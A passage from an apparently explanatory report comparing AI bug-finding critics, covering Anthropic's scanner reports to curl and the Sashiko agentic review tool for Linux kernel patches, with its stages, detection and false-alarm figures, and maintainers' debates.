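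The more common mistake was overstating a bug's severity. Anthropic's service labelled 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Many of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had run into. Curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of the 36 as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg notes that human reporters also misjudge severity.

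Real faults also take more time than invented ones, since someone has to fix them. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still open. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

By then the volume of reports had forced a change of policy. About ten reports arrived each day during one week in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. From 26 October the project asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described this as a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers.

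### Sashiko's eleven stages

Linux kernel developers send proposed changes, called patches, to mailing lists for review. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a critic that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. Google, Gushchin's employer, provides the computing power, and the Linux Foundation owns the project. Sashiko can give its model the patch, related commits and other kernel files.

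It builds on prompts by the kernel developer Chris Mason, which others also use directly. kernel-patches' *Kernel patch review prompts* describes them as extra context for Claude Code, ideally paired with a tool that looks up function definitions and shows which functions call which. The prompts include a guide to false positives, according to NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*. They mostly look for bugs that a patch introduces, but Mason's *AI review prompt updates* (2026) added a check for patches whose descriptions mention syzkaller, an automated tool for finding kernel bugs. For these patches, the critic also has to check that the bug being fixed is real.

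Sashiko divides its review into eleven stages, listed in the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the tool's documentation:

- Stages 1 to 7 each examine the patch from a different angle: its overall aim, whether the code does what its description says, the order of execution, memory and other resources, locking, security, and hardware.
- Stage 8 merges duplicate concerns.
- Stage 9 compares the remaining concerns with those that earlier stages considered and dismissed. It keeps a concern only if it survives a check against the code.
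- Stage 10 verifies what is left, removes false positives and estimates severity.
- Stage 11 writes the review as an email with comments beside the relevant lines.

If Sashiko reviewed the shop's `last_orders` function, one stage might flag a possible crash for customers with fewer than `n` orders, while another might rule it out because Python can safely slice a short list. Stage 9 would compare the two findings and check the code. If every earlier stage made the same mistake about Python, only stage 10 could catch it, and it might well repeat the mistake because it uses the same model. None of the stage descriptions mentions building the kernel or running a test.

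### Detection and false alarms

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that had reached the official kernel. The test used the `Fixes:` lines that kernel developers can add when they repair a bug, which name the commit that caused it. These should be more reliable than tracing bugs with `git blame`, as CRBugBench did, because a person chose the commit. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs (53.6% in the current documentation), up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Mason's prompts had earlier found half of 300 known regressions. If Gushchin's team improved Sashiko's prompts by testing them on the same 1,000 bugs, it could score lower on new ones.

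The documentation says this is "in some sense" above the human level, because human reviewers had missed all these bugs. But choosing only missed bugs guarantees that humans score zero, just as the choice of bugs set their score at 50% on CRBugBench. The 53% is a good estimate of what Sashiko could add to human review. It doesn't show whether Sashiko could replace the reviewers, since Sashiko may miss many of the bugs they catch.

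The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The documentation puts the rate at "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and says most of these cases are a grey zone. A reader commenting on LWN (2026) gave a possible example, in which the warning's reasoning was right but the problem it described can't happen in the current code. Such a warning might still persuade a developer to add a comment for whoever changes the code next.

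Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, cited a higher error rate while arguing that Sashiko should be a mandatory part of review there. He said that about 60% of its reviews found actual bugs. Another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that this counted whole reviews, and that the rate for individual comments was worse. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) summarised the dispute and counted 466 findings in 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. At that average, 100 reviews would contain about 228 findings. If 60 of those reviews each contained exactly one real bug, about 26% of the findings would be real bugs. If every finding in those 60 reviews was real, the share would be about 60%.

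Neither figure fits a false-alarm rate below 20%, unless many of the other findings were true but weren't bugs. Gushchin had acknowledged in the announcement that Sashiko sometimes nitpicks or reports too many low-value issues. The two estimates may also refer to different versions of the tool.

### Complaints and replies

In a first reaction on the mailing list, the day after the announcement, Stoakes (2026) wrote that Sashiko had got "quite a bit wrong" and produced much more noise than Mason's prompts did with Claude. But it had also found real bugs in Stoakes's own patches, which Stoakes planned to fix. Stoakes wanted fewer false positives before Sashiko sent reviews by email.

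Gushchin (2026) replied that Mason's prompts were at first heavily biased against false positives, which meant missing real issues. Gushchin suggested either emailing only reviews with critical or high-severity bugs, or sending every review to the patch's author and copying in maintainers only for serious concerns. Gushchin promised not to turn on public email for any part of the kernel without its maintainers' agreement.

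Gushchin wanted a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to measure false alarms properly. Stoakes doubted that the kernel had any, and Gushchin agreed that this was the difficulty. The short programming exercises had the same problem on a smaller scale, since many of their supposedly correct programs had bugs.

A critic can also report a real bug to someone who didn't write it. bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, sorted the findings by subject using text patterns, without judging whether they were correct. About 9% concerned bugs that were already in the surrounding code. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up more than a quarter of the text on average. Developers who receive these reviews may feel obliged to deal with the old bugs. Another 12% of findings concerned interactions between the patch and existing code. These were the longest, at 103 words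 on average, because the critic had to describe both sides of the conflict.

iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, an LWN reader's comment, pointed out a risk that the detection test ignores. Developers sometimes change working code in response to a wrong comment. If Sashiko caught half the bugs in a set of patches but led developers to introduce twice as many, the kernel would get worse and its score would still be 53%. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the kernel.

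By April, Stoakes was "very much excited by and in favour of" AI review, and the remaining concern was how to fit it into maintainers' work. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that in July another dispute over Sashiko led Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, to defend AI as "clearly a useful" tool.

### Who pays for checking

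The two projects' critics differ in who runs them and in how much evidence comes with a finding.

| | Invented reports to curl | OSS Scanner at curl | Sashiko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays to run the critic | The sender | Anthropic | Google |
| Checks the findings | curl's security team | curl's maintainers, with public help | Patch authors and maintainers |
| Reproduction | Made up, in Stenberg's example | Supplied | Not among the eleven stages |
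| Code the critic could read | Unknown | The whole project | The patch and other kernel code |

In every case, the people who check the findings aren't the ones who pay to generate them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours, which the company priced at $128,000, or about $400 for every dollar spent on the scan. Contrast Security sells security products and has an interest in such comparisons, but half an hour per finding is short by curl's standards.

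Sashiko's findings are probably easier to check than reports to curl, because many of them go to someone who has just written the code. Its operators can also adjust the prompts when maintainers complain, as Mason did for one part of the kernel after reading developers' replies. curl's team could not control how strangers prompted their chatbots.

Access to the whole project probably helps prevent invented functions, since a critic can look up a name before using it. The critic can still misjudge the code, as OSS Scanner's backwards report and Stoakes's complaints show. A working reproducer is stronger evidence but harder to supply for the kernel. A driver bug may appear only on a particular device, and a locking bug may need two processors to reach the same data at almost the same moment. If Sashiko reported only what it could reproduce, it would probably raise fewer false alarms but miss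 many such bugs.

Kernel developers disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable in return. One LWN reader argued that a tool that can look up related code and understand variable names can be allowed a higher rate than older automated checkers. Another, pm215, replied that a false report takes the same effort to check, no matter which tool produced it.
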